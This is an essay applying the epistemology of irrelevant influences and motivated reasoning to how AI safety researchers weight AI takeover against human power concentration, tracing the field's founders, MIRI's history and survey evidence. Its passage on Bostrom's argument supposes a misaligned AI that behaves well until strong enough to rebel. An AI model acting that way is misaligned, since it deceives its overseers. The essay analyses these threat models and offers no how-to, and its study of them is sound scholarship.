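White thinks Cohen's discovery should trouble Cohen only because it shows that other intelligent people disagree with him. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip describes two cases White uses to argue for this. In No Correlation, many people disagree about some question, and their opinions are scattered at random. In Correlation, just as many people disagree, but you can predict which side someone is on from their background or interests. White holds that Correlation gives you no more reason to lose confidence than No Correlation does.

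An obvious objection is that Cohen should still worry if Harvard had no graduate students, but he had good reason to think that any it took would reject the distinction. White agrees, but thinks that disagreement still explains why he should worry. Clever professors can make a strong case even for a false view, so thinking about these imaginary students reminds Cohen that Harvard's professors disagree with Oxford's.

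Vavova replies that someone *could* disagree with any belief, so a defender of White's hypothesis has to explain why some merely possible disagreements matter and others don't. Even if every troubling case involved disagreement, the disagreement might not be what makes it troubling. If a dictator has brainwashed the whole population, nobody disagrees, but a citizen who finds out about the brainwashing should still worry. Vavova concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of error. They often suggest different errors. When two people add up the same figures and get different totals, one of them has probably just made a slip, whereas an influence such as brainwashing suggests a mistake that affects much of a person's thinking.

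Worsnip adds a reason to think that Correlation really is worse. Students may want to fit in with their department, which can lead them to look for arguments that support the local view. If opinions line up with departments, it is more likely that students on *both* sides have reasoned this way, whereas randomly scattered disagreement shows at most that one side has reasoned badly.

An institute that hired only people who feared AI takeover would be a hard case for White's hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the more strictly the institute selected for that fear, the less reason its researchers would have to doubt their estimates, because they would hear less disagreement.

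### Possible and probable error

Vavova describes a case called Primed to separate harmless influences from damaging ones. You take part in an experiment where you watch a short video and then see data on whether pets help chronically ill old people, a subject you know nothing about. You find the data so compelling that you buy your grandmother a puppy, although she hates animals. You then learn by email that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way. All the primed participants found the data compelling. The experimenters can't tell you which group you were in.

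You have a 50% chance of having been primed. You may have been in the other group and judged the data well, but you can't reasonably conclude that you were lucky enough not to be primed because pet therapy works and you believe it does. The experimenter could reasonably think herself lucky not to have been primed, because although somebody might have primed her too, she has no particular reason to think so.

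A friend who remarks that we might all be brains in vats has only mentioned a possible error. The error becomes probable if the friend confesses to having tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and won't tell you how it landed.

Vavova draws the *Good Independent Reason Principle* from these cases: if you have good independent reason to think that you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence in it to match, as far as you can. "Mistaken" here covers being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. A researcher who puts 60% of AI risk on takeover when her evidence supports 40% is mistaken in this sense, even if a takeover does happen.

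A more demanding rule would require you to lower your confidence whenever you *lack* independent reason to think that you are reliable. Vavova calls this the *No Independent Reason Principle* and rejects it because nobody can give an independent reason for thinking that they aren't a brain in a vat. The rule would also require every AI forecaster to lower their confidence, because there is no record of past catastrophes against which to check how they divide the risk. Under the Good Independent Reason Principle, the critic has to produce some evidence of error.

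The principle doesn't determine which way to revise. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen imagines a hiker who concludes from weather data that there is a 50% chance of rain. If she then learns that she tends to be too optimistic about the weather, she should raise her estimate. A researcher who has absorbed her colleagues' fear of takeover might have to lower takeover's share, while one who marks it down because she is sick of hearing about it might have to raise it. Someone who learns only that something has distorted their judgement may not be able to correct for it.

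There is also no general rule about how far to revise. In Vavova's example, you would have more reason to worry if the chance of priming were 70%, and less, but still some, if it were 30%. How far to revise also depends on how strongly the cues affect people who see them. You might have a weak reason to become much less confident, or a strong reason to become slightly less confident.

### What to set aside

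It is hard to say exactly what an "independent" reason must be independent of. Vavova's short answer is that it must be independent of the belief in question and of the arguments and evidence for it. Christensen shows why this answer needs more care, beginning with a puzzle about birthdays.

Alicia learns from a reliable source that exactly one of Karla and Kayla was born in May, and that either Kayla was born in May or the twins Layla and Lola both were. She concludes with 99% confidence that if Karla was born in May, then Layla was too. (If Karla was, Kayla wasn't, so the twins must have been.) She then learns that someone slipped her a drug that affects this kind of reasoning. People who take it feel clear-headed, but 30% of their confident answers are wrong. Christensen thinks that Alicia should lower her confidence to about 70%, even though her reasoning was faultless.

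She should judge her answer by how often people in her condition are right when they feel confident about a puzzle like this. She mustn't argue that her premises are true and her conclusion follows from them, so the drug had no effect on her today.

Alicia has to set aside the support that her premises give to the conclusion, whoever does the reasoning. If she set aside only the reasoning she did under the drug, she would still have the premises, and since they guarantee the conclusion, she could go straight back to 99%.

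But she shouldn't set aside all the evidence. Suppose you and a friend divide a restaurant bill in your heads and get different answers. You are normally equally good at this, so you should become less confident. But you also know that your friend makes mistakes when the total contains sevens, and today's total has three. You learned about the sevens from the bill, which is also the evidence for your answer, and you should still take them into account. Christensen therefore suggests that you set aside only the evidence's *direct bearing* on the answer, and still use facts about the evidence, and about how you reasoned from it, to judge how reliable you were. He offers this as a sketch that still needs testing on harder cases.

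On this account, a researcher who attributes 60% of the risk to AI takeover can't defend her institute's hiring by saying that the arguments for takeover are good and so it was right to hire people who accept them. That would be like Alicia's reply about the drug. But she can take into account that she has spent four years on alignment and a weekend reading about coups, or that she regularly shows her arguments to people eager to refute them, because she can use these facts about her reasoning without assuming that it was any good. Her four years of study make her a better judge of how AI systems might go wrong, but with only a weekend's reading on coups, she is a poor judge of how that danger compares with a human power grab.

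Some facts, like the bill, have two uses. If developers can't reliably tell what goals their models have, this is part of the case for expecting a takeover, and it also makes the behaviour of future models hard to forecast. While the researcher judges her own reliability, she has to stop using this fact as evidence for a takeover, but she can still use it as evidence that forecasting is hard.

Someone whose other beliefs all rested on the one in question would have nothing left to judge it by. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose other beliefs all rest on his belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction, and accepts that her principle wouldn't require him to revise that belief. This is a little awkward, because it seems to excuse the people whom an influence has shaped most thoroughly. But hardly anyone is in that position on AI, since what a researcher knows about hiring, grants or military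 coups doesn't depend on whether takeover is the largest danger.

### Luck, and evidence that permits more than one answer

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have told Cohen not to worry. According to Vavova, Dworkin held that someone with good reasons for a belief can keep it and consider it lucky that their upbringing led them to it. If the reasons were good before the person learned of their upbringing's influence, they are still good afterward.

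This is right about the reasons, but it is hard for the believer to follow. Vavova points out that if you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief. You should also doubt what you learned from a biology textbook that turns out to be badly out of date. In Dworkin's view, evidence about how well you have judged the evidence never matters, however damning, and he accepted this consequence.

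Worsnip discusses a cleverer argument for the same conclusion, from the philosopher Eyal Tal. Suppose you are warned that your belief is irrational. If the belief fits your evidence, the warning is misleading, and if it doesn't, the warning is superfluous, because your evidence already required you to give the belief up. Since you know the warning is one or the other, you should ignore it. Worsnip answers that a warning can be useful even if it adds nothing to what your evidence already requires, because you may not have noticed what your evidence requires. A perfect reasoner wouldn't need such a warning, but the rest of us can't assume that we have already judged the evidence correctly.

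*Permissivism*, the view that the same evidence can sometimes make more than one belief rational, offers another way to answer the worry. When scientists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, it seems harsh to say that one side must be irrational. Perhaps one scientist gives more weight to simple theories and another to theories that explain a lot, and both ways of thinking are reasonable. Similarly, two researchers who have read all the same papers might attribute 60% and 30% of AI risk to takeover, and both might be rational. If so, the first needn't worry on learning that she would have said 30% had she trained elsewhere.

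Vavova replies that even on this view people can fail to meet their own standards, and an irrelevant influence can be evidence that they have. She reports that the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, a defender of permissivism, thinks it usually removes such worries but makes an exception for Cohen, because his discovery may show that he reasoned in ways that conflict with his other beliefs and standards. Many takeover estimates could have the same problem. A researcher may think that anyone who compares two dangers should examine both, and then realise that she has examined only one. Permissivism doesn't remove the doubt about her 60% estimate, because she didn't follow her own standards in reaching it.

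### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Schoenfield has also raised doubts about *higher-order defeat*, the idea that evidence of your own bad reasoning can take away your justification for a belief. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines how such evidence affects a person's probabilities, using the example of a pilot flying from London to Philadelphia whose employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She starts at 50%, studies the gauges and becomes confident that she does. Then ground control tells her that she has been suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that makes pilots no better than chance at this kind of reasoning while everything feels normal. Most people think she should go back to about 50%.

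The usual rule for updating probabilities gives a different answer. Under this rule, when you learn something, you should adopt the probability you would have given earlier on the supposition that it was true. Before take-off, a pilot who reasons perfectly would say that if the gauges give these readings, there is very probably enough fuel. She would say the same if she also supposed that she would be short of oxygen when she read them, because the state of her brain makes no difference to how much fuel is in the tank. So by the usual rule she should ignore ground control, which seems reckless.

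This difficulty doesn't arise with ordinary instruments. Suppose you are 80% confident that the wall next door is red, and you go in and it looks red. Then you learn that your colour vision gets such walls right only half the time, whatever their colour. Out of 100 such cases, 80 walls are red and 40 of those look red, while 20 are not red and 10 of those look red. So 40 of the 50 walls that look red are red, which is 80%, the same confidence you had before you looked.

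Schoenfield considers treating the pilot's reasoning as another instrument, whose reading is "these gauges support there being enough fuel". For the pilot to end up at 50% after this instrument fails, she must have started at 50% on whether the gauge readings support there being enough fuel or too little. But if 50% was the rational starting point, the gauge readings on their own don't favour either conclusion. A pilot who had thought this through would know that, so she couldn't sensibly judge that they support there being enough fuel, and she would already know that the instrument's reading is false.

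Schoenfield doesn't conclude that the pilot should fly on. She suggests that the pilot is unsure what she would conclude after careful reflection, and normally treats her reflective opinion as an expert's. When the pilot learns about the hypoxia, she stops trusting that opinion about fuel, without ever having to doubt what rationality requires.

The dispute affects some forecasters more than others. The newcomer who borrowed her estimate from a survey relied on an unreliable instrument in the ordinary sense, as in the wall example. The puzzle arises for researchers who weighed the arguments themselves and now doubt how well they did it. Like the pilot, they can still have good reason to be less confident, but philosophers disagree about why.

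The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes *level-splitters*, philosophers who say that the pilot should stay confident about the fuel while also believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. The entry reports Sophie Horowitz's objection that if the pilot did this on many flights, she could check her conclusions against her own confident beliefs, find that she had been right every time, and decide that hypoxia had never affected her. A forecaster who said "takeover makes up 60% of the risk, though I have probably misjudged the evidence" would be in much the same state, and it is hard to see how a government should use the 60%.

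### Beliefs that suit the believer

Worsnip looks in more detail at one kind of independent reason, the suspicion of *motivated reasoning*, in which a wish to believe something affects how a person collects and weighs evidence. For example, a billionaire studies the arguments about tax and comes to believe that income tax is theft. A conservative judge tries to follow only the plain original meaning of the law and finds, in case after case, that it supports conservative rulings. Both are sincere and can defend their views with sophisticated arguments, but the beliefs suit them so well that an observer suspects motivated reasoning.

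Worsnip's argument has three steps. A convenient belief is some evidence of motivated reasoning, because otherwise it is a coincidence that the person ended up with the belief that suits them. Motivated reasoning is some evidence that the belief is irrational, because it usually involves giving too much weight to one side. Evidence that a belief is irrational should make you less confident in it. The judge's case is worse than the billionaire's because the coincidence has happened repeatedly.

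White recommends that someone in this position reassess their arguments. Worsnip thinks this is an especially poor remedy here, because people who reason in a motivated way don't notice that they are doing it, and the same wish will affect the reassessment. For example, when the billionaire rereads his favourite economists, he finds them as persuasive as before.

The belief that takeover is the largest AI risk is convenient for people whose salaries, grants and reputations depend on it. A safety researcher at an AI company may also find it more comfortable to fear the company's models than the company itself. But few people want to think that they and their children may die in a takeover. The critics' beliefs can be convenient in the same way.

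Many people probably went into AI safety because they already feared takeover. If so, motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain why their belief fits their job. The job could still make the belief harder to give up, so these researchers may be slow to lower takeover's share when new evidence comes in. That is a weaker charge than saying they made up the figure to suit themselves.

### When to look further

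When people learn what influenced a belief, it is sometimes unclear whether they should keep it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these cases *gray*. For example, Silvia, a historian of medicine, finds confidential documents showing that the Soviet authorities contained an outbreak of plague in the late 1930s. A friend who hasn't read them says that Silvia can't trust her own judgement because she grew up in a communist household. Silvia describes herself as apolitical. The friend's remark is worrying but seems too weak to make her give up her conclusion.

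Yarandi says that Silvia has a reason to *do* something, and another of his examples shows what this might be. Jane has spent two months in a library studying the daily life of Catherine the Great, and has concluded that the empress sang Homer in the bath. She then hears that someone has replaced documents with forgeries in one of the city's 800 or more libraries. This gives her a good reason to telephone the library, but isn't enough to make her give up her belief. When she calls, she learns that more than 90% of its historical documents had been replaced before she began. She now has to give up her belief, because she knows more about the same forgery.

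If the library had refused to tell her anything, Jane could have looked for the same story in other archives. In Yarandi's view these inquiries are praiseworthy but optional, and Jane does nothing wrong *as a believer* if she loses interest in Catherine and never makes the call. Yarandi allows that Jane's job might require more of her. That exception would cover many AI forecasters, such as those who advise governments or tell other people what to work on.

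The choice between keeping a belief and giving it up is less sharp for someone who thinks in probabilities. If each of 800 libraries is equally likely to be the one with the forgeries, the chance that it is Jane's is about one in 800, so she can lower her confidence very slightly and also phone to check. A researcher with a rough 60% for takeover could adjust it by a point or two and then find out more. She could ask how her institute chose its staff, to learn more about the influence on her estimate, or spend some months studying power concentration, so that the influence matters less. Studying power concentration is probably the better use of her time, since it would improve her estimate however the staff were chosen.

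### What should worry a takeover researcher

Much of what people say about the origins of AI safety only reminds researchers that they could be wrong. White would never have believed that David Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy, but that gives him no reason to doubt the date. Worsnip's explanation is that nothing about studying philosophy suggests it led White to judge the evidence on Hume's birth badly. Similarly, a researcher may have become interested in takeover because she read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That would become evidence of error if it came with something more, such as a finding that the book's readers end up equally worried whether or not anyone shows them the best objections.

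A correlation like Cohen's would be more serious. Suppose a graduate has offers from two institutes, one that studies AI alignment and one that studies how democracies collapse. She thinks they are equally good and tosses a coin, which sends her to the alignment institute. Some years later, like most of her colleagues, she attributes 60% of AI risk to takeover. She then finds that people at the other institute have read the same papers and attribute 60% to power concentration. At least one group is wrong. Unless she has independent reason to think the other group is more likely to be wrong, she should move her estimate toward theirs.

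The graduate may not argue that her institute is the better one because it gets takeover right. But Vavova describes a version of Cohen's case in which he could keep his belief. If the leading philosopher at Harvard had been far more charismatic than his counterpart at Oxford, Harvard's students would have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly, and Cohen could have known this without assuming anything about analytic truths. The graduate could look for a similar difference, and might find that only her institute pays people to attack its own conclusions. Or she might point out that her colleagues know how developers train AI systems, which is a good independent reason to trust them on whether those systems are likely to be misaligned. But a risk share also depends on the chance that a president or a chief executive will seize power, and knowing how AI systems are trained isn't much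 of a reason to trust them on that.

The coin toss also shows that the graduate can still have reason to worry even though she now has excellent arguments. White admits that you should worry if you discover that a coin in your head settles your moral opinions, but he says this is because you aren't really reasoning. In Worsnip's version, the coin settles only which conclusion you will reach, and you still reason your way there by the best arguments available for it. The discovery seems just as disturbing. An institute can have the same effect on its staff if it teaches them the best arguments for one conclusion and leaves them to guess at the best arguments for the other.

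A researcher may also have good independent reason to suspect a particular gap in her figures. If she divided up the risk starting from a list like the one in the 2020 survey, which had no entry for rule by a small group, she knows that she may have left something out. She can know this without judging whether the arguments for takeover are sound. She can also infer the likely direction of the error, since a danger missing from the list is more likely to have too small a share than too large a one.

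## Checking whether the origin story is true

The 2020 survey's list had no entry for rule by a small group, and a researcher can correct for that without knowing why it was missing. According to the origin story, it was missing because the field took its priorities from Bostrom and Yudkowsky and has kept them ever since. This causal claim may be false. Perhaps people compared the dangers, found takeover the largest, and would have found the same if neither founder had written anything.

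If the story is true, people who learned about AI risk from the founders or their readers should put more of the risk on takeover than equally well-informed people who learned about it elsewhere. They should keep that weighting even after giving up the arguments that first supported it, since those arguments weren't why they held it, and new evidence should change it little. These predictions are about takeover's *share* of the risk, so showing that the founders made people more worried about AI in general wouldn't be enough.

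### The founders' readers

In biology, a *founder effect* occurs when a population shares an unusual trait because the few individuals that started it happened to have it. People in AI safety have borrowed the term to complain about their own field. One long-standing contributor blames Yudkowsky for three lasting habits: planning to build a safe AI before anyone else builds a dangerous one, treating decision theory as the most important open problem in philosophy, and assuming that AI researchers can do better philosophy than philosophers. The contributor admits to having perhaps objected too mildly, because they were already interested in decision theory and the field's respect for it suited them.

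None of those habits is an opinion about which catastrophe is likeliest. Another insider makes a more relevant complaint, that people who discuss AI risk have been too quick to dismiss the idea that a world run by a few humans could be as bad as one run by AIs, partly because Yudkowsky either didn't believe this or didn't want to emphasise it. He may not have wanted to emphasise it because everyone has an interest in solving alignment, whereas talk of bad human rulers starts a quarrel over who should control the machines. This is one participant's tentative guess about another's motives, but if it is right, the field neglected power concentration for a reason unrelated to how likely it is, which would support the origin story.

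The founders had ways to spread their concerns. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes MIRI's description of LessWrong, the discussion site he started in 2009, as a key venue for recruitment. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter story about rational thinking, and several of MIRI's larger donors first came across the institute through it. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his writings with bringing them into the field.

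Suppose we found that Yudkowsky's readers put 60% of AI risk on takeover and that other AI experts put 30% on it. The gap could arise because his arguments are good and the others haven't heard them, because he writes persuasively despite having bad arguments, or because people who find takeover implausible stop reading after a few pages, so that only the worried ones count as readers. AI experts who know least about safety research do tend to be the least worried about catastrophe, but that correlation is also hard to interpret. They may be calm because they haven't read the arguments, or they may have been unworried already and so not bothered to read them.

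A convincing test would compare people who had ended up with different teachers by chance, like the graduate who tossed a coin between two institutes, and would ask them about coups as well as takeover. The 2020 survey wasn't designed for this, but it counts against the crudest version of the story, in which the founders passed on an agreed view of how the risk divides among scenarios. Its respondents came from organisations that included MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and they disagreed widely. Every scenario had someone who thought it very likely, but according to the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 64% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or less to at least three scenarios.

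### A conclusion that outlived its argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on a *discontinuity*, a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities from modest to overwhelming. This assumption supported several parts of the argument. A single system can overpower the world only if it is far ahead of every other system. Developers can't learn to control such systems by trial and error if they can't recover from the first serious mistake. And a misaligned AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel is more likely to surprise everyone if no weaker AI has already tried this and been caught.

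Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, traced how the arguments changed when people stopped relying on this assumption. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace still treated misalignment as the source of danger but described a slower disaster, in which AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their influence. Others argued for working on AI because people might misuse it, because it could make war between great powers more likely, or because competition might wear away what we care about. Adamczewski found that most of the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one, and that it was often unclear which of them motivated a particular person.

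If a researcher gives up an argument and her estimate doesn't change, something else was supporting the estimate. Suppose she attributes 60% of AI risk to takeover and would attribute only 40% to it without the discontinuity. When she gives up the discontinuity, she should move to 40%. If she then reads Christiano and finds his argument worth another 20 points, she can reasonably return to 60%. But if she said 60% the whole time, including the months before she read Christiano, then neither argument was giving much support to her figure. It would also be a strange coincidence if hundreds of people gave up one argument, found another and all returned to their original estimates. Worsnip was suspicious of the conservative judge for a similar reason.

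There is some evidence that people were convinced before the new arguments were well developed. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview with Garfinkel, then a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. He had at first found the classic arguments quite convincing but had come to doubt several of them. He was more sympathetic to some of the newer ones, but said that many of these consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year. If the whole case had depended on those posts, he wouldn't have felt comfortable advocating for millions of dollars of spending and large numbers of career changes, both of which were already happening. He also said that very few sceptical experts had gone through the arguments and written down where they disagreed.

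This doesn't show that people were unreasonable. The field was growing, and its new members may have brought new arguments with them. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but nobody counted them as part of the field. If different people held the old and new arguments, it may be that nobody kept a conclusion after losing the reason for it.

Some people were also less confident in a discontinuity to begin with than it seems. A researcher might have thought one only 20% likely and still worked on it because the result would be so terrible. If she then lowers her estimate to 10%, she may sensibly continue the same work. Garfinkel himself still supported the growth of AI safety research, since he knew of few better ways to improve the long-term future.

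People can be right about something before they can explain it correctly. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move, and suggested that forces from the tides and the earth's rotation push them. Physicists showed that these forces are far too weak. But Wegener had noticed that coastlines and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic match, and half a century later geologists found a mechanism that works. The equivalent observation about AI might be that nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful system the goals they want. If that is true, it is a reason to worry whether or not there is a sudden jump, and the jump was only a mistaken or unnecessary detail about how the trouble would start.

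The comparison works less well for takeover's share of the risk. In bgarfinkel, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel points out that once people stop describing a sudden disaster and talk about humanity "losing control of its future", it becomes less clear that misalignment is the problem. Nobody chose for farming to replace hunting and gathering, or for slavery to become common. Competition or failed diplomacy could leave most people powerless and unhappy even if AI systems do exactly what their users intend. If people moved from the sudden story to the gradual one but kept classing the risk as misalignment out of habit, they gave takeover a share of the risk that belongs elsewhere, which would be a founder effect on the weighting.

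It is hard to check whether this happened. Adamczewski recorded a change in the arguments people gave, but not in their probabilities. The 2020 survey came a year later, so there are no earlier answers to compare it with. Nobody can therefore say whether takeover's share fell when the discontinuity went out of favour, or by how much.

### How MIRI came to worry

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, thinks the origin story gets the founders' incentives backwards. On his account, MIRI was founded to build artificial general intelligence as fast as possible. Its founders had a motive to think such AI was important but none to think it was frightening, and their friends were transhumanists and libertarians, who liked optimism about technology. Yudkowsky became worried in the first few years when he examined his own assumption that everything would go well, and Bensinger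 says the institute lost the support of Peter Thiel, its first big donor, as a result.

Yudkowsky's autobiographical essays fit this account. *Raised in Technophilia* says that at nine he read a book by Jerry Pournelle that answered people who were predicting famine and trying to regulate nuclear power out of existence. His father used to say that today's system would have outlawed the car to protect saddle-makers. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls looking back in late 2002 on the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. As a young man, he had expected a superintelligent machine to be supremely moral. *Timelines* dates his discovery that it might not be moral to sometime between 2000 and 2003.

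Yudkowsky wrote those essays in 2008, after years of warning people about AI, and a convert has some reason to exaggerate how much his views changed. Bensinger was defending his own employer in an argument about whether it was biased. But Yudkowsky's enthusiasm is clear from what he wrote before his conversion. "The Plan to Singularity", which he published on 1 January 2000, describes how to bring superhuman AI into existence.

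In other respects the history is less simple than Bensinger's version. In July 2000 the institute's official mission was already to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that acts for humanity's benefit, so the institute had some concern about the alternative from the start. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, agrees that the institute was aware of the risks even when it aimed to build advanced AI, and says it isn't clear when it turned from building to safety. The change seems to have been slow. In 2008 the institute was still paying for work on OpenCog, a project to build general AI. It added the words "improve the probability of humanity surviving" to its mission statement in 2010, and in 2013 its main aim became to make sure that the arrival of smarter-than-human AI went well, whoever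 built it.

Thiel's funding also fits poorly with Bensinger's account, which says that he lost interest within a few years because the institute had become too gloomy. Thiel's first matching fundraiser began in December 2005, about three years after Yudkowsky looked back on his old designs with alarm, and Timelines describes Thiel and his foundation as important funders until 2015. His enthusiasm may have faded long before the payments stopped, but the institute's worries didn't cost it much of his money for most of a decade. Evidence from other funders supports Bensinger better. In 2012 GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, explained publicly why it did not plan to recommend the institute, so worrying about AI was not an easy way to win over philanthropists at that time.

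It seems likely that Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether AI was dangerous, and that neither his upbringing nor his friends pushed him to. This weakens the idea that the founding focus was an accident of temperament. It is much less relevant to the comparison with human power grabs, because the change was from expecting a good AI to fearing a bad one. Yudkowsky did think about whose wishes a powerful AI should serve. In 2004 he proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which the AI should do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster, as far as their wishes agree. But this proposal was about how a well-meaning builder should design the AI, and it did not estimate how likely it was that someone with bad intentions would build one first.

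### Warnings from before the field existed

The fear of losing control to machines is much older than either founder's work. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, which would leave us far behind. He called such a machine the last invention humanity would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden traces the idea from Good to the writer Vernor Vinge, who drew heavily on Good in a 1993 essay and mentioned the physical extinction of the human race as a possible result.

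So any version of the origin story in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky invented the worry is false. But the people who raised it didn't all arrive at it independently. Vinge got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good, and the founders later took it up. Most of the early writers were also guessing, and Burden describes nearly all the thinking before 2000 as extremely speculative. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was delighted by the same prospect.

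The early writers also give little support to the weighting. In 1950, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned that a person or a small group might use machines to increase their control over everyone else. A decade later, he warned that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. So both of today's worries were present at the beginning. The field that formed around Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed one of them much further than the other, and we can't tell from the age of the ideas whether it had good reasons.

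### Have people changed their minds?

The best evidence that the field responds to argument is that 69% of respondents to the 2020 survey had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario. If respondents had absorbed the founders' best-known prediction and stopped thinking, most wouldn't have lowered their probability for it.

The figure is less useful for the weighting. The survey treated two other misalignment scenarios separately, both from an essay that Christiano published in 2019. A researcher who joined in 2015 might have put 50% of AI risk on the *Superintelligence* scenario at first, and by 2020 put 15% on that and 35% on Christiano's two scenarios together. She would be one of the 69% and would have thought hard about how a disaster might happen, but she would still put half of the risk on misaligned AI. We'd expect answers like hers if researchers had kept the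 conclusion after giving up the original argument for it. Another respondent might have moved the same 35 points to war and misuse, which would count strongly against the origin story, but the 69% figure counts both respondents the same way.

The survey also noted that almost all of the scenarios apart from *Superintelligence* had become prominent only in the previous four years. Some respondents had joined before then, so part of the shift may come from people giving some weight to scenarios that nobody had described to them when they started.

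*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* argues that the social circle around AI risk makes it harder for people to update their views. It gives the anecdote of a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. His estimate had obviously moved, but his friends resisted the idea that it should affect what he did. Someone who gets this reply every time may stop mentioning their lower estimate of the risk, and then publicly stated estimates will change more slowly than private ones.

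Garfinkel and Adamczewski both worked at the institute Bostrom founded while they were examining his arguments. This is also some evidence against the origin story, because a community that only passed on its founders' views would be unlikely to pay people to look for flaws in them.

### Risks that are hard to analyse

Garfinkel has another explanation for why people worry so much about misaligned AI, one that doesn't involve the founders. He observes that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists have tested models and records of past temperature changes. People who study misaligned AI have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may be quite unlike future ones. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk and calls the case for it the most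 speculative in the book.

Garfinkel supposes that when we first hear about an alarming possibility, we might reasonably give it a 10% chance of leading to disaster, and that there is about a 90% chance we'd become less worried if we could study it properly. If we studied ten such risks, nine might fall to 1% and one rise to 91%, which would keep the average at 10%. An eleventh risk that nobody could study would stay at 10%. It would then rank above nine of the other ten, though we would have learned nothing bad about it.

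Garfinkel thinks people who then work on the eleventh risk aren't being irrational. They may expect that clearer thinking would probably reassure them, but they can't think about it more clearly, so they can't rule out that it is the one in ten that turns out to be terrible. Their work will probably look misguided afterwards, much as fire insurance looks like a waste of money to someone whose house didn't burn down.

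This explains why people might worry more about AI than about climate change. It is less clear whether it explains how they weigh one AI risk against another. We know quite a lot about how people seize power, because there have been hundreds of coups, but next to nothing about how an AI would do it. If knowing about those coups has made us less worried about human plotters, AI takeover could get more weight merely because it is harder to study. But past coups needed soldiers who were willing to obey, and AI might remove that need, so the history may be a poor guide to power concentration too.

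Garfinkel's explanation is compatible with the founders' influence, and may even allow for more of it. He notes that when evidence is weak, people's starting points matter a great deal. Some seem to begin near 50% and ask for evidence that AI *won't* kill everyone, while he and others begin low and need evidence to go higher. Suppose two people see evidence that is twice as likely if takeover is coming than if it isn't. Someone who starts at 50% goes up to 67%, and someone who starts at 5% goes up to about 10%. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, they would end at 99% and 84%, and their starting points would matter much less. A founder who gave people their starting point would therefore have the most lasting influence on questions where nobody can yet get good evidence.

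These explanations make different predictions about how estimates will change from now on. If takeover's share is high only because takeover is hard to study, it should change as the evidence improves, and people who never read Yudkowsky should change their estimates about as much as people who did. If the founders' influence is keeping it high, their readers should change their estimates more slowly than others who see the same results.

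### Asking the same questions of everyone else

People who disagree with takeover-weighted estimates may also be influenced by their employers, their friends and what they read. Bensinger finds pressures in every direction. Machine learning researchers would rather not believe that their work is dangerous. Academics want to sound respectable, and it is hard to publish on AI catastrophe in a leading journal, so it is easiest for them to ignore the subject. Journalists like dramatic predictions, whether good or bad. Among effective altruists, worrying about AI at all used to look cranky, but by 2023 the leading funders were worried, and the comfortable opinion was a moderate estimate, high enough to take seriously but lower than MIRI's.

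Bensinger thinks MIRI's conclusions are right, so it is convenient for him that the pressures roughly cancel out. But he makes a good point about method when he says that explanations by incentive should sometimes fail. A critic can say that an AI company calls its models safe because it wants to sell them, or that it says they could destroy the world because it wants to make them sound powerful. A critic who is ready with either explanation hasn't learned anything from what the company said.

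An AI company's financial interest could make its estimate of the probability of takeover too low, but its estimate of takeover's share of the total danger from AI too high. The company has a commercial reason to think takeover is unlikely, because frightened governments might stop it from releasing its products. But if it has to admit to some danger, it may prefer to admit to misaligned AI rather than a coup by its own executives. Misaligned AI is a reason for the company to do more safety research, whereas a possible coup is a reason to take power away from the company.

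Many critics of the field study the harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or loans. Some have struggled for years to get funding and attention, and then seen both go to people who worry about superintelligence and sometimes dismiss their work. They have good reason to be annoyed. But they would also have reason to see takeover as a distraction whether or not it was a serious danger, which is the same fault they find in the field.

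The people who want more work on power concentration are an especially useful comparison because they weigh the risks differently. A small group, including Davidson and Hadshar, also founded their subject. Interest has grown quickly, partly for reasons that bear on the risk. AI systems turned out to understand human wishes better than many people had expected, which makes alignment look easier. Progress has been gradual enough for ambitious people to see what is coming and make plans, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond.

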